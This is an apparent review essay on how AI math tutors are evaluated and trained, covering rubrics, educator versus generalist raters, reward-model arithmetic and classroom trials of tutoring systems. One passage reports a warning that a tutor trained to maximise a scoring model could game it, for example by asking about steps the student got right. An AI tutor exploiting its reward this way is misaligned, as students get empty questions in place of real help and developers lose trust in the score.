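The makers of the benchmarks don't seem to have replied in print. They could argue that a rule against giving solutions suits the situations in which they apply it. Daheim and colleagues, who use a similar scoring rule, say their work concerns students who mostly understand a topic and are practising it. They exclude direct instruction, where a teacher introduces something new. The rule is more reasonable within those limits, but some students who make a mistake during practice turn out not to have understood the topic.

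The vague wording of LearnLM's rubric usefully lets an expert who has read the conversation decide what "too quickly" means for that student. TutorMoments instead uses a vote taken beforehand by teachers who often disagreed. TutorMoments' scoring is also somewhat uneven, because tutors lose marks for over-scaffolding at every moment but face no matching penalty for pushing a student too hard.

The criticism is therefore strongest against rules that always treat revealing the answer as a fault, and weaker against LearnLM's pair of items.

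### Whether a rubric can replace expertise

If a rubric could capture what experienced teachers look for, developers could hire generalist raters and give them the rubric. The most direct test of this idea comes from graphic design. For *Almost an Expert* (2016), Yuan, Luther and colleagues had experts and novices give feedback to student designers. Some in each group used a rubric written by experts, and the others had none. The experiment separates the effect of expertise from the effect of the rubric, which none of the tutoring studies does.

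According to Frens and colleagues' summary, crowd workers without criteria tended to comment on surface features, while those given criteria wrote reviews as valuable as the experts'. The student designers who received the feedback judged its value, and they may have found the two kinds equally useful even if the experts and novices disagreed about what was wrong with the design.

Yuan and colleagues' result may not carry over to rating tutors. Their novices were writing feedback on designs, and a rubric can remind a writer to mention layout or colour. A rater comparing two tutoring replies has to decide which suits the student. A rubric can tell the rater to consider whether the student is ready for less help, but the rater still has to recognise that readiness. Design critics can also see the whole design, while a tutor's rater has to infer what the student understands from a few lines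 of working.

Frens and colleagues' own experiment is closer to tutoring because it used homework answers from Brainly. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated 273 answers from one to five stars and were paid five cents per rating. Three workers rated each answer without criteria, three gave it a single rating after reading the criteria, and three rated it separately on each criterion.

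The criteria made the workers slightly stricter, lowering the average single rating from 3.98 stars to 3.78. The workers also became a little more consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far raters' scores rise and fall together, went from 0.49 to 0.57.

To check the workers' accuracy, the researchers rated 50 of the answers themselves and treated their own ratings as the expert standard. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62.

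| Criterion | Researchers' average | Crowd workers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate: meets the asker's need | 4.25 | 4.17 |
| Understandable | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| Generalizable: helps the asker solve similar problems | 2.88 | 3.39 |

The workers' ratings were close to the researchers' on the first two criteria. On the third, whether an answer is generalizable, the workers gave half a star more, even though they had read the researchers' definition. This criterion is the closest of the three to teaching.

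The correlation of 0.62 is also weaker evidence for rubrics than it looks. Frens and colleagues don't give a matching figure for workers who rated without criteria, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the rubric. And because the experts designed the criteria, agreement with them doesn't show how closely the workers would have matched independent teachers.

The Brainly users who had written the answers, however, found the ratings less helpful when they came with criteria. In interviews, they generally agreed with the criteria but put the asker's wishes first, and some said that askers often just wanted the answer. One felt that the rater wanted them "to do more than is necessary to answer the question". A more expert rater might well have annoyed them just as much, because the disagreement was about whose goal the answer should serve.

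No published experiment on rating tutoring replies seems to have varied both the use of a rubric and the raters' teaching expertise. In such an experiment, agreement between generalists and teachers would be a poor measure of the rubric's success, because a rule such as "prefer the reply that gives less away" would probably increase agreement even in cases where most teachers would otherwise have said the student needed more help. A better test would be whether generalists with a rubric could tell those cases from the ones that call for rigour.

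In one comparison in the tutoring evidence, different raters used the same wording. Daheim and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the instructions they had given their teachers, with three examples for each question. The table shows how often the teachers and the model judged a reply actionable.

| Who wrote the reply | Teachers | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 42.5% | 87% |
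| GPT-3.5, no information about the error | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, given the type of error | 37.5% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, given a description of the error | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, given a comparison of solutions | 27.5% | 26% |
| Flan-T5, no information about the error | 25% | 76% |
| Flan-T5, given a description of the error | 35% | 84% |

The teachers and the model gave very similar figures for three of the four versions of GPT-3.5. Their figures differed widely for the human tutors and for Flan-T5, a smaller model that the researchers had trained for tutoring. The teachers scored only 40 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points, but that is too small to explain gaps of more than 40 points.

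One possible explanation is that the rubric settles some cases better than others. If a reply solves the whole problem, the rubric's line about revealing the solution decides the score, and almost any careful rater will apply it the same way. If a reply is a hint, the rater has to judge whether this student could use it. In one published example, a human tutor responds to a mistake about eggs and bacon with a simpler problem about cats and dogs. A rater could reasonably see this as a useful step or as a distraction.

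The teachers agreed little among themselves on this question (kappa was 0.13), so their scores aren't a firm standard, and Llama 3 is no substitute for a human generalist. But if the explanation is right, developers could have generalists or a language model check whether replies disclose the solution, and save the teachers' time for judging which hints a student could use.

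## Training models on educators' preferences

If teachers choose hints and other raters choose solutions, a tutor trained on teachers' choices should give more hints. Nobody seems to have tested this by training two tutors that differ only in who judged the replies. The available evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments that changed something else.

In May 2024, Jurenka and colleagues left open whether future work should collect preferences from learners, educators or both. They had trained LearnLM-Tutor only on example conversations, without a reward model for teaching, although they thought reward models and reinforcement learning were the most promising way to build a good AI tutor. As far as they knew, nobody had yet collected human preferences about pedagogy for this purpose.

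In its next report, the team asked raters a different question, whose answer depends less on who the rater is, rather than choosing between learners and educators.

### Rating how well a tutor follows instructions

After the first report, schools, education companies and Google's own product teams told the LearnLM team what they wanted from an AI tutor. Their needs varied so much that the team gave up on training the model towards a single definition of good teaching. It concluded in *LearnLM* that the ideal behaviour is "best left to the developer or teacher to specify".

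The team therefore opened each training conversation with a different system instruction about teaching. For the student who wrote x = 10, the instruction might be to ask one question at a time and not to state the value of x until the student has tried twice. The model writes replies, and raters label how closely each one follows the instruction. The hint (reply B) follows it, and the full solution (reply A) doesn't, though reply A might be fine once the student has tried twice. The rater has to keep track of the conversation but not decide what would teach this student best.

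The team trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores in reinforcement learning. They found this significantly more effective than training on example conversations alone, and noted that the labels often capture subtle differences in how a tutor interprets an instruction over a long conversation. At every stage, the team mixed its teaching data into Gemini's general training data so that the model could learn to tutor without losing its other skills.

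The team's account of the training calls the people who supplied the labels only "raters" and doesn't give their qualifications, so they could have been teachers, generalists or both. The team describes the educators who tested the finished model, but doesn't say that they also labelled the training data.

The raters' expertise may have mattered little for some instructions. The team distinguishes hard constraints, such as "do not reveal the answer", from soft ones, such as "use a motivating tone". A generalist who knows some algebra can check whether a reply reveals the value of x as well as a teacher can. But the team notes that instructions about teaching tend to be complex and hard to verify. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a question guides the student, and a teacher's judgment might be more useful in such cases.

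The evaluation doesn't show how the raters influenced the model either. The team built LearnLM from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it attributes the reviewers' preference for LearnLM over that model to the added teaching data. That data included example conversations, preference labels and prompts for reinforcement learning. The main results don't include a version trained without the preference labels or one trained on labels from a different group of people. If the raters were generalists, the results therefore don't show whether labels from teachers would have produced a better tutor.

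### How many educators a mixed pool needs

The choice of raters could matter much more if they answered an open question, such as which reply is more helpful. Suppose generalists choose the hint (reply B) over the solution (reply A) 35% of the time, and educators choose it 70% of the time. These percentages are invented. A reward model fitted to one group's choices gives the hint a lead equal to the log-odds of choosing it:

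- generalists: ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62
- educators: ln(0.70/0.30) = +0.85

A negative lead means the reward favours the solution. If educators supply a share e of the judgments, the pool prefers the hint with probability 0.35 + 0.35e. With 10% educators, this probability is 38.5% and the hint's lead is −0.47, so training still pushes the model towards solutions. The lead becomes positive only when the probability exceeds 50%, which requires more than about 43% educators (e = 0.15/0.35).

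The last column of the table shows how often the trained model would write the hint if it had written both replies equally often before training. The penalty weight β is 0.2, as in the earlier example.

| Educators' share of judgments | Pool prefers the hint | Hint's lead in reward | Hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.0% | −0.62 | 4% |
| 10% | 38.5% | −0.47 | 9% |
| 25% | 43.8% | −0.25 | 22% |
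| 43% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 52.5% | +0.10 | 62% |
| 75% | 61.3% | +0.46 | 91% |
| 100% | 70.0% | +0.85 | 99% |

Adding educators has the largest effect near the tipping point. Increasing their share of judgments from zero to 10% raises the share of hints by about 5 percentage points, while increasing it from 43% to 50% raises it by 12. Ten educators among 100 raters could reach the tipping point if each judged nearly seven times as many pairs as each generalist, or if the developer weighted their judgments that much more heavily.

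The share of educators needed to change the result also depends heavily on how often the generalists choose the hint. If they chose it 45% of the time, 20% educators would be enough. If the two groups agreed, as they nearly did about quiz sessions in Google's May 2024 study, the mix of raters would make no difference.

With more than two replies, a reward model can rank one reply above another that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and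 that the reward model can fit any set of scores.

Reply C names the student's mistake and leaves the correction to the student. Suppose generalists make 60% of the judgments and always rank the solution first, then C, then the question about the +6. Educators make the other 40% and always rank C first, then the question, then the solution. The solution beats each of the other replies 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Reply C beats the solution 40% of the time and the question every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks C first, even though most judgments favour the solution over C.

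Although the educators are outnumbered, their first choice, C, wins here, but only because the developer included the question in the comparisons. If raters compared just the solution and C, the solution would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this kind of scoring gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the generalists falsely ranked the question above C, C's average would fall to 40% and the solution would win.

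Real groups may differ less than the ones in these examples. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of general chatbot replies, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant subject, though that doesn't mean they knew how to teach it. When the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order, and no model's win rate differed by more than 2.8 points between them.

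A gap of 35 points would be extremely unusual for a whole model in data like this. A gap that large could still exist for one type of reply, such as hints, because averaging over all kinds of request would hide a strong disagreement about them. Jha suspects that reward models inherit the differences between groups, but did not train any to test this.

### One reward model for hints and solutions

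The LearnLM team's method avoids much of this contest because the reward model receives the system instruction along with the reply. If s is the instruction, then:

P(B preferred to A | s) = σ(r(s, B) − r(s, A))

The same reply can now have a high reward under one instruction and a low reward under another. Suppose half the conversations tell the tutor to hold back the answer and half tell it to show a full worked solution. Raters judge only which reply follows the instruction, and generalists pick that reply 85% of the time, educators 95%. (These numbers are invented too.)

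When educators make up 10% of the pool, raters pick the reply that follows the instruction 86% of the time. The hint scores 1.82 higher than the other reply when the instruction is to hold back, and 1.82 lower when it is to solve the problem. One reward model can learn both preferences. If the developer removed the instructions from its input, the two halves of the data would cancel out and the two replies would score the same.

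Replacing all the generalists with educators would widen the gap from 1.82 to 2.94, but the same reply would win under each instruction. The choice of raters determined which reply won under the open question, but here it only affects how reliably the model follows the instruction, and whoever writes the instruction decides whether the student gets a hint.

This works less well when the instruction is vague. Raters told that a tutor should "help when needed" would have to rely on their own ideas of teaching, so generalists and educators would differ again. The LearnLM team also found vague instructions counterproductive in its example conversations, because the model learns to ignore them. A student who opens a chatbot with no teaching instruction gets the default behaviour set by the rest of the training data.

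Where no instruction settles a disagreement among raters, developers could at least make it visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tried it on data from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the one that better refused a harmful request. The method detected that the data mixed conflicting aims, without labels showing which raters had which aim. With pooled tutoring judgments, it might give a wide range of scores to a reply that offers a hint, where an ordinary reward model would score that reply only slightly above the alternative, as if raters had little preference.

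### Where tutoring preferences come from

Published projects that train on tutoring preferences rarely ask teachers to choose between replies. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review, describes preference data built from synthetic replies, from predictions of whether a student will answer correctly, and from how the conversation develops. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) trains on the choices of a language model that plays students with different profiles, and warns that these choices are not evidence of what real students prefer.

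*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* each trained a model to score tutors' replies. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) trained a tutor, and *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steered a tutor without retraining it.

| Project | What decided which reply was better in training | Teachers' part |
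|---|---|---|
| Macina and colleagues | Fixed rules, applied partly to human annotations | Wrote some of the preferred replies |
| *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* | A weighted score, and a language model told to improve or worsen replies | Wrote some of the replies |
| Petukhova and colleagues | One language model wrote a reply and another made it worse | Wrote some example conversations |
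| Fawzi and colleagues | A language model named the teaching move in each reply | Tried the finished system |

Teachers contributed to all four projects, but none used teachers' choices between replies as training labels. The 96 high school teachers in the study by Xu and colleagues also judged a tutor only after it was trained. *PERSA* (2026) comes closer, with a reward model for written feedback whose preferred replies are ones that professors wrote or instructors preferred. *PERSA* is designed to copy a professor's style as well as to be correct, so a high score could mean that a reply sounds like the professor.

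### A scoring model that prefers questions

Macina and colleagues built their pairs from three sources. In 22,753 pairs based on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, a guiding question is always preferred to the matching solution step. In 3,615 pairs from *MathDial*, a teacher's early question to a student is always preferred to the written solution to the problem. The remaining 4,521 pairs come from MRBench, where human annotators had scored replies on eight qualities. In these pairs, the preferred reply is the one with more of the desired qualities.

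A model trained on these pairs learns to prefer hints because the rules favor them, regardless of what a teacher would have chosen for a particular student. The *MathDial* pairs also use only the first three teacher messages in each conversation. This excludes the later messages, where Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison showed that the human tutors gave more answers away when students were stuck.

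The researchers tested the scoring model on 482 pairs, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's rewrite of it. The model should score the rewrite higher.

| Training data | Expert's reply scored higher |
|---|---|
| GSM8K pairs | 60% |
| *MathDial* pairs | 77% |
| MRBench pairs | 80% |
| MRBench and *MathDial* pairs | 84% |

General-purpose reward models did only slightly better than chance on this test, which suggests that models learn little from ordinary preference data about how expert and novice tutoring differ. The table shows that the choice of training pairs matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human judgment, because the sources also differ in size, in the kind of text they contain and in what counts as a bad reply. A written solution isn't addressed to the student, so a model trained on *MathDial* could do well partly by giving higher scores to anything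 that sounds like a conversation.

In one published example, a student is working out the cost of mini croissants for 48 sandwiches and wrongly assumes that each sandwich takes two croissants. The model gives 7.66 to a reply that addresses the mistake by asking how many croissants a sandwich needs. It gives 7.47 to a reply that asks why the student multiplied 24 people by 2, although that step was correct. A human teacher's reply that sets up most of the calculation scores −1.91. In this example, whether the reply asked a question affected the score far more than whether the question addressed the mistake.

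The scoring model doesn't always give low scores to replies that reveal the answer, though. Among the novice tutors' replies, one that explained a rectangle problem and gave the final answer scored in the middle half, while one that offered only "Incorrect answer" and some encouragement scored in the bottom quarter.

Macina and colleagues used the model to test tutors but did not train one with it, so they don't show that training on its scores would change a tutor's behaviour. They warn that a tutor trained to maximise the score might exploit it. A tutor could do this by asking about correct steps, for example.

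### Annotators with computer science degrees

The 2026 reward-modelling study started from the same MRBench annotations as Macina and colleagues but treated revealing the answer very differently. Macina and colleagues had counted all eight qualities equally, while the 2026 researchers guessed how much each should count and gave the most weight to locating the mistake, offering guidance and being coherent. Under their weights, revealing a correct final answer takes 0.125 points off a reply's score, out of a possible 4.55. The two teams therefore derived different preferences from the same human labels, and neither had asked the annotators which reply was better.

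The researchers then did ask people. Four annotators, each with at least a master's degree in computer science or natural language processing, compared pairs of replies. The paper mentions no teaching experience. Afterwards they discussed their choices and agreed on an order of priorities:

1. Get the facts right.
2. Identify the mistake.
3. Guide the student step by step.
4. Address the core misunderstanding.
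5. Avoid revealing the final answer.
6. Be clear and coherent.

They added that giving the solution is better if the conversation shows that guidance hasn't worked. This is close to what the educators in Google's studies wanted, but it came from people who weren't recruited as teachers. Although they aren't typical crowd workers either, the list is some evidence that a rater can value hints without a background in education.

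The annotators' kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.25 or less for the Prolific teachers in earlier sections. Some of the annotators' pairs were easy, but their kappa was still 0.62 on pairs with similar weighted scores. People from one academic field may share assumptions about good tutoring, so the annotators' higher agreement doesn't show that they judged it better than the teachers did.

The researchers also tested whether language models could replace the annotators. They gave three models four versions of the prompt: a basic one, one with guidelines, one with the list of priorities and one with a checklist. On 337 pairs, the models matched the human choice 58% to 66% of the time. The prompt with guidelines worked best, with 66% agreement for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 64% for GPT-4.1.

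This comparison probably understates what written guidance can do. The basic prompt already included the instruction that a tutor should guide the student towards the solution instead of revealing it. So the study compares short guidance with longer guidance, and has no prompt that leaves "better" undefined. The longer checklist did not beat the guidelines.

For training, the study used 2,979 pairs of replies ranked by the weighted score and 11,346 pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4 had made a reply better or worse in a specified way. The researchers tested the reward models on 414 pairs that reflected the four annotators' choices. The smallest model scored 68% when trained on the weighted pairs alone. It scored 74% after the researchers added pairs in which the better reply identified the mistake more clearly, or pairs in which it addressed the misunderstanding more directly. The scoring model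 from MathTutorBench scored 69%.

Adding pairs in which the worse reply revealed the answer gave 67%, slightly below the starting point. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign that training the model to rate such replies lower helped it predict these people's choices. The 74% also calls for caution, because it is the best result from 17 mixtures tried on the same test, and two larger models gained at most one point from the same additions.

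All of these mixtures use the same raters. The researchers acknowledge that teachers with other philosophies, or students of different ages, might rank the priorities differently. To find out, they would need other people to judge the same pairs.

### Tutors trained or steered with preference pairs

Petukhova and colleagues then trained AI tutors. They had GPT-5 write replies to students' wrong solutions and GPT-4.1 make each reply worse in one of five ways, such as revealing the final answer. They trained on the resulting 29,390 pairs using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each pair without building a separate reward model.

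Their clearest evidence that preference data can change a tutor concerns accuracy. The best version of their tutor often miscopied numbers from the problem or the student's work. The researchers added 20,000 pairs in which the only fault in the worse reply was an altered number, then repeated the preference training. The share of replies that GPT-5 judged factually correct rose from 60.1% to 70.1%. The model and the method stayed the same, so the new pairs probably caused most of the improvement. The researchers did not run a similar test that changed only the pairs about revealing answers.

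Ten students and professors in natural language processing then compared the tutors' replies in 35 conversations. They preferred the final tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons. They most often rejected GPT-5's replies for revealing the final answer and supporting the student's reasoning less well. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the two tutors might be equally good.

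It is also unclear how much the preference training contributed to people's judgments. The annotators preferred the final tutor in just 35.3% of its comparisons with the version trained only on examples. The rest included both ties and losses, and the percentage doesn't separate them.

In *PIVOT*, Fawzi and colleagues kept the language model's weights unchanged and learned sets of numbers, called steering vectors, that they add to its internal activity as it writes. Each vector pushes the tutor towards one of seven moves, such as hinting, asking the student to explain a step, or directly stating the answer. A preference for one reply over another in this work doesn't mean that the reply teaches better.

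To learn the hint vectors, the system generates replies, and a second language model labels the move in each one. The system marks replies labelled as hints as preferred and the others as rejected. To learn the vectors for stating the answer, it marks replies that state the answer as preferred. The same student and pair of replies can therefore produce opposite preferences, as with LearnLM's system instructions, and the person using the tutor chooses between them.

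Using a language model as the judge instead of human raters adds a risk that its judgments may be closer to those of crowd workers than to those of experts. Jha found that three language models agreed more with crowd workers than with experts on general chat, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The risk is probably small in *PIVOT*, because the judge only has to name a move, which is much easier than deciding which move the student needs. The judge's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 160 replies (kappa was above 0.89).

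Fawzi and colleagues recruited 30 primary school maths teachers on Prolific to make that decision. The teachers set sliders for six of the moves and regenerated the conversation until they were satisfied. Then they compared the result with a conversation produced with all the sliders off, and 73.3% preferred their own. Because they could adjust only one of the two conversations, this is better evidence that teachers like having control than that the vectors improve teaching. It also doesn't show whether they preferred hints, since one of the sliders was for direct explanation.

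### Changing only the raters

To test how educators' preferences affect training, researchers could extend the matched comparison of teachers and generalists proposed earlier to a few thousand pairs of hints and solutions. They would train one reward model on each group's labels, use each to train a copy of the same tutor, and count how often the two tutors gave hints to new students. They should also check which students got hints, because a tutor that gave them to everyone would have learned the teachers' average preference but not their judgment about who should get one.

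Two training runs can produce different tutors even with the same raters. The researchers would therefore need to split each group of raters in half and train a tutor on each half's preferences. If the teachers' two tutors differed from each other as much as they differed from the generalists' tutors, the choice of raters would explain little of the difference between the two groups' tutors.

Researchers could save money by training only the reward models at first and checking how often the models rank replies differently. They could already try this on general chat, because MultiPref keeps the labels from crowd workers and experts separate. The trial would show whether a disagreement over 9.2% of the clearest pairs still appears after training.

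## Whether replies that educators prefer lead to more learning

When educators say that one reply shows better tutoring than another, they usually mean partly that the student will learn more from it. Researchers could check this prediction by testing the students afterwards. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared educators' ratings of tutoring replies with measured learning, either reply by reply or tutor by tutor.

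Ratings could be useful even if they predicted learning rather poorly. Suppose the ratings of replies correlate at ρ with the replies' true effects on learning, and both follow a bell curve. The higher-rated of two replies then leads to more learning with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 60% if ρ is 0.3 and 67% if ρ is 0.5. A model trained on thousands of such pairs could become a better tutor, although it would also learn whatever else the raters liked. The experiments so far provide some evidence about ρ but no estimate of it.

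### Expert preferences and exam scores

The GRE study by Northcutt and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because it has both expert preferences and test scores for most of the same AI tutors. Students took a 27-question test, spent an hour with a randomly assigned tutor and then took a second test on the same concepts. Those with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than a control group that watched unrelated videos.

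The expert tutors clearly preferred some AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems to others, and rated Anthropic's Opus models especially highly. But students' average gains with the 12 AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, with no statistically significant difference among the tutors (p = 0.755). Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting ranked first in average gain, while Opus 5 ranked tenth.

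The study was too small to rank the tutors by how well they taught, so this doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Each tutor had about 160 sessions, which gives its average gain a standard error of about 1.2 points. If all 12 had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between their averages, and the actual figure was 1.3. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two tutors only if one was nearly 5 points better, which is most of the benefit of having an AI tutor at all. Even if the experts had ranked the tutors correctly, their ranking could have matched these scores badly.

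The experts also judged plans and problems, not replies. Northcutt and colleagues scored the conversations using six rules based on behaviours that research on learning recommends, such as asking for an explanation or inviting an early attempt. Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between these scores and students' gains, calculated from the published averages, is about zero (−0.01). The human tutors scored lower than any of the AI tutors, yet their students gained 14.9 points. This comparison is rough because the human tutors spoke on video calls while the AI tutors typed. Still, a tutor can evidently teach well without showing many of these behaviours.

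Northcutt and colleagues also tried giving the AI tutors longer instructions, with advice most educators would recognise, such as getting an attempt from the student before giving hints. In a pilot with maths questions, students gained 8.9 points on average with the long instructions and 14.3 with the short ones. With two later models, students gained 3.6 and 4.6 points more under the long instructions. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the later groups took part at different times, so it is unclear whether the advice helped.

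The study's public data would allow a better test. In each comparison, the experts saw a plan that an AI tutor had made for a student's session, next to an alternative from another AI tutor. They judged plans for 381 students, 340 of whom were in the main experiment. Researchers could check whether students learned more when the experts had preferred the plan from their own session. With 340 students, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15.

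### What tutors changed in live lessons

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi that recorded educators' judgments of replies while students waited for them. The trial ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. When students in the control group got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a pre-written hint about their mistake. Students in the tutoring group entered a text chat instead, and the platform randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision.

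All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. In the supervised chats, LearnLM was instructed to be Socratic and not to give the answer. It drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The 76.4% in the trial's summary also includes drafts in which the tutor changed only one or two characters, nearly always an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful content.

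Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, accounting for 44.3% of edits, or about one in nine of all drafts. Another 33.6% of edits made the message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. The pacing edits typically let a student who had found the answer move on. One tutor described how students reacted to LearnLM's attempts to dig deeper: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In one pacing edit, LearnLM had asked a student with the right answer to explain why it was right, and the tutor replaced the question with a one-sentence explanation.

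These tutors often corrected a model for asking too much. The experts who preferred LearnLM in Google's earlier studies were reading finished transcripts, whereas a tutor in a live chat can see a student losing patience and has to deal with the result. The tutors' edits are therefore good evidence about when educators think a hint has stopped being useful.

Approval is weaker evidence because a tutor who approves a draft thinks it is good enough to send, not necessarily better than what they would have written. When asked what was most useful about LearnLM, 82.4% of the tutors chose the ability to support several students at once. A tutor with several chats open has good reason to accept a passable draft.

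The students' results, adjusted for their earlier performance, were as follows.

| Outcome after a first mistake | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row gives the best measure of learning, because students faced a new problem on a new topic. Supervised LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, so an advantage is likely, but the two could be equal.

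A little more caution is warranted because the tutored sessions came from only 74 students, and the published analysis doesn't seem to account for repeated sessions by the same student beyond adjusting for each student's earlier performance. The last row also includes only students who started the next unit on the same day, which happened after about 70% of the LearnLM sessions and 75% of the human ones. If weaker students were more likely to stop after a LearnLM session, this would make LearnLM look better than it was, though the gap between 70% and 75% could be due to chance.

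Even if LearnLM's advantage were certain, it would not show that the tutors' preferences predicted learning. Students never saw the drafts that tutors rejected, so the trial doesn't compare preferred replies with rejected ones. A reader commenting on *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*, Eedi's announcement of the results, pointed out that students in the supervised sessions were in effect getting two tutors. The benefit could have come from LearnLM's drafts, the tutors' edits or the combination.

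Eedi could test the edits directly by sending either the original or the revised message at random whenever a tutor revised a draft but thought the original was also acceptable. An 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference on the next unit would require about 1,200 sessions in each group, and a single edited message probably has a much smaller effect. The trial had 328 LearnLM sessions and 376 human ones for this outcome.

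Another trial offers indirect evidence that the teaching methods educators favour help students learn. FutureEd's *Research Notes* summarises a Stanford experiment with 1,000 elementary school students, in which some tutors could choose from replies suggested by an AI tool called Tutor CoPilot. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the tutors were 10 percentage points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking. The researchers think the better teaching caused the gains. That may be right, but the tool could have changed much else about what tutors wrote, and the experiment didn't randomly assign the requests for explanation.

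### Hints, answers and an unaided exam

A school experiment in Turkey gives much clearer evidence about what happens when students can get answers on demand. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students one of three kinds of help with maths practice: textbooks and notes, a plain GPT-4 chatbot called GPT Base, or GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to give hints instead of answers.

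Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, describes the four 90-minute sessions, each with a normal lesson, then practice with the assigned help, then an exam without help. The exam problems tested the same concepts as the practice problems, and both counted towards students' grades.

| Group | Practice, compared with textbook group | Unaided exam, compared with textbook group |
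|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which is what educators fear will happen with full solutions like reply A. Students who got hints avoided the harm, but they did no better than they would have with a textbook.

The experiment supports a general preference for hints over answers on request, but the two chatbots differed in more than their use of hints. Teachers helped write GPT Tutor's instructions, which included the correct solutions. GPT Base was not given the solutions and answered correctly only 51% of the time. Some of its harm may therefore have come from students copying wrong answers, which any rater who knew the maths could have objected to. A fairer test of hints alone would give both chatbots the solutions.

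No educators rated the replies in this experiment either. If they had, they might have approved of GPT Tutor in general without being able to tell which of its hints worked. The result also doesn't rule out that students can learn from solutions. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tested worked solutions written by ChatGPT as help with maths problems. Students who received them had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. A student who reads a solution after trying a problem may use it differently from one who asks for the answer at the start.

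Students overestimated how much they had learned. According to Dolan, those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found the opposite error in university physics, where students learned more from active classes but felt that they had learned less. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) tests whether eight pedagogy criteria predict how helpful students find individual feedback messages, but it does not treat perceived helpfulness as learning.

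### Labels from students' next answers

If ratings are an uncertain guide to learning, developers could try to leave out the raters and prefer whichever reply leads the student to answer correctly. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a tutor partly in this way. For each point in a conversation from *MathDial*, they collected a human tutor's reply and replies from three language models. They then gave every reply two scores:

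- y, the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, as predicted by a separate model
- r, GPT-4o's overall score on a pedagogy rubric, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

The combined score is s = λy + (1 − λ)r, where λ sets the weight on the predicted answer. The researchers mostly used λ = 0.5. They counted one reply as better than another if its combined score was more than 0.1 higher, which produced 9,662 preference pairs. They first trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then trained it further on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

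In one example, a student calculating the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen leaves out the cost. GPT-4o's reply works out the profit on half a dozen and ends with a question about the total. The trained model's reply is only a question about what $50 divided by 2 is. Both replies get full marks on the rubric, but the predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.59 for GPT-4o's question and 0.84 for the easier one. The easier question therefore gets the higher combined score, 0.92 compared with 0.80.

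The averages on the test conversations show how little the two scores had to do with each other.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| Llama, prompted only | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama trained on human tutors' replies | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama trained on GPT-4o's replies | 0.47 | 8.93 |
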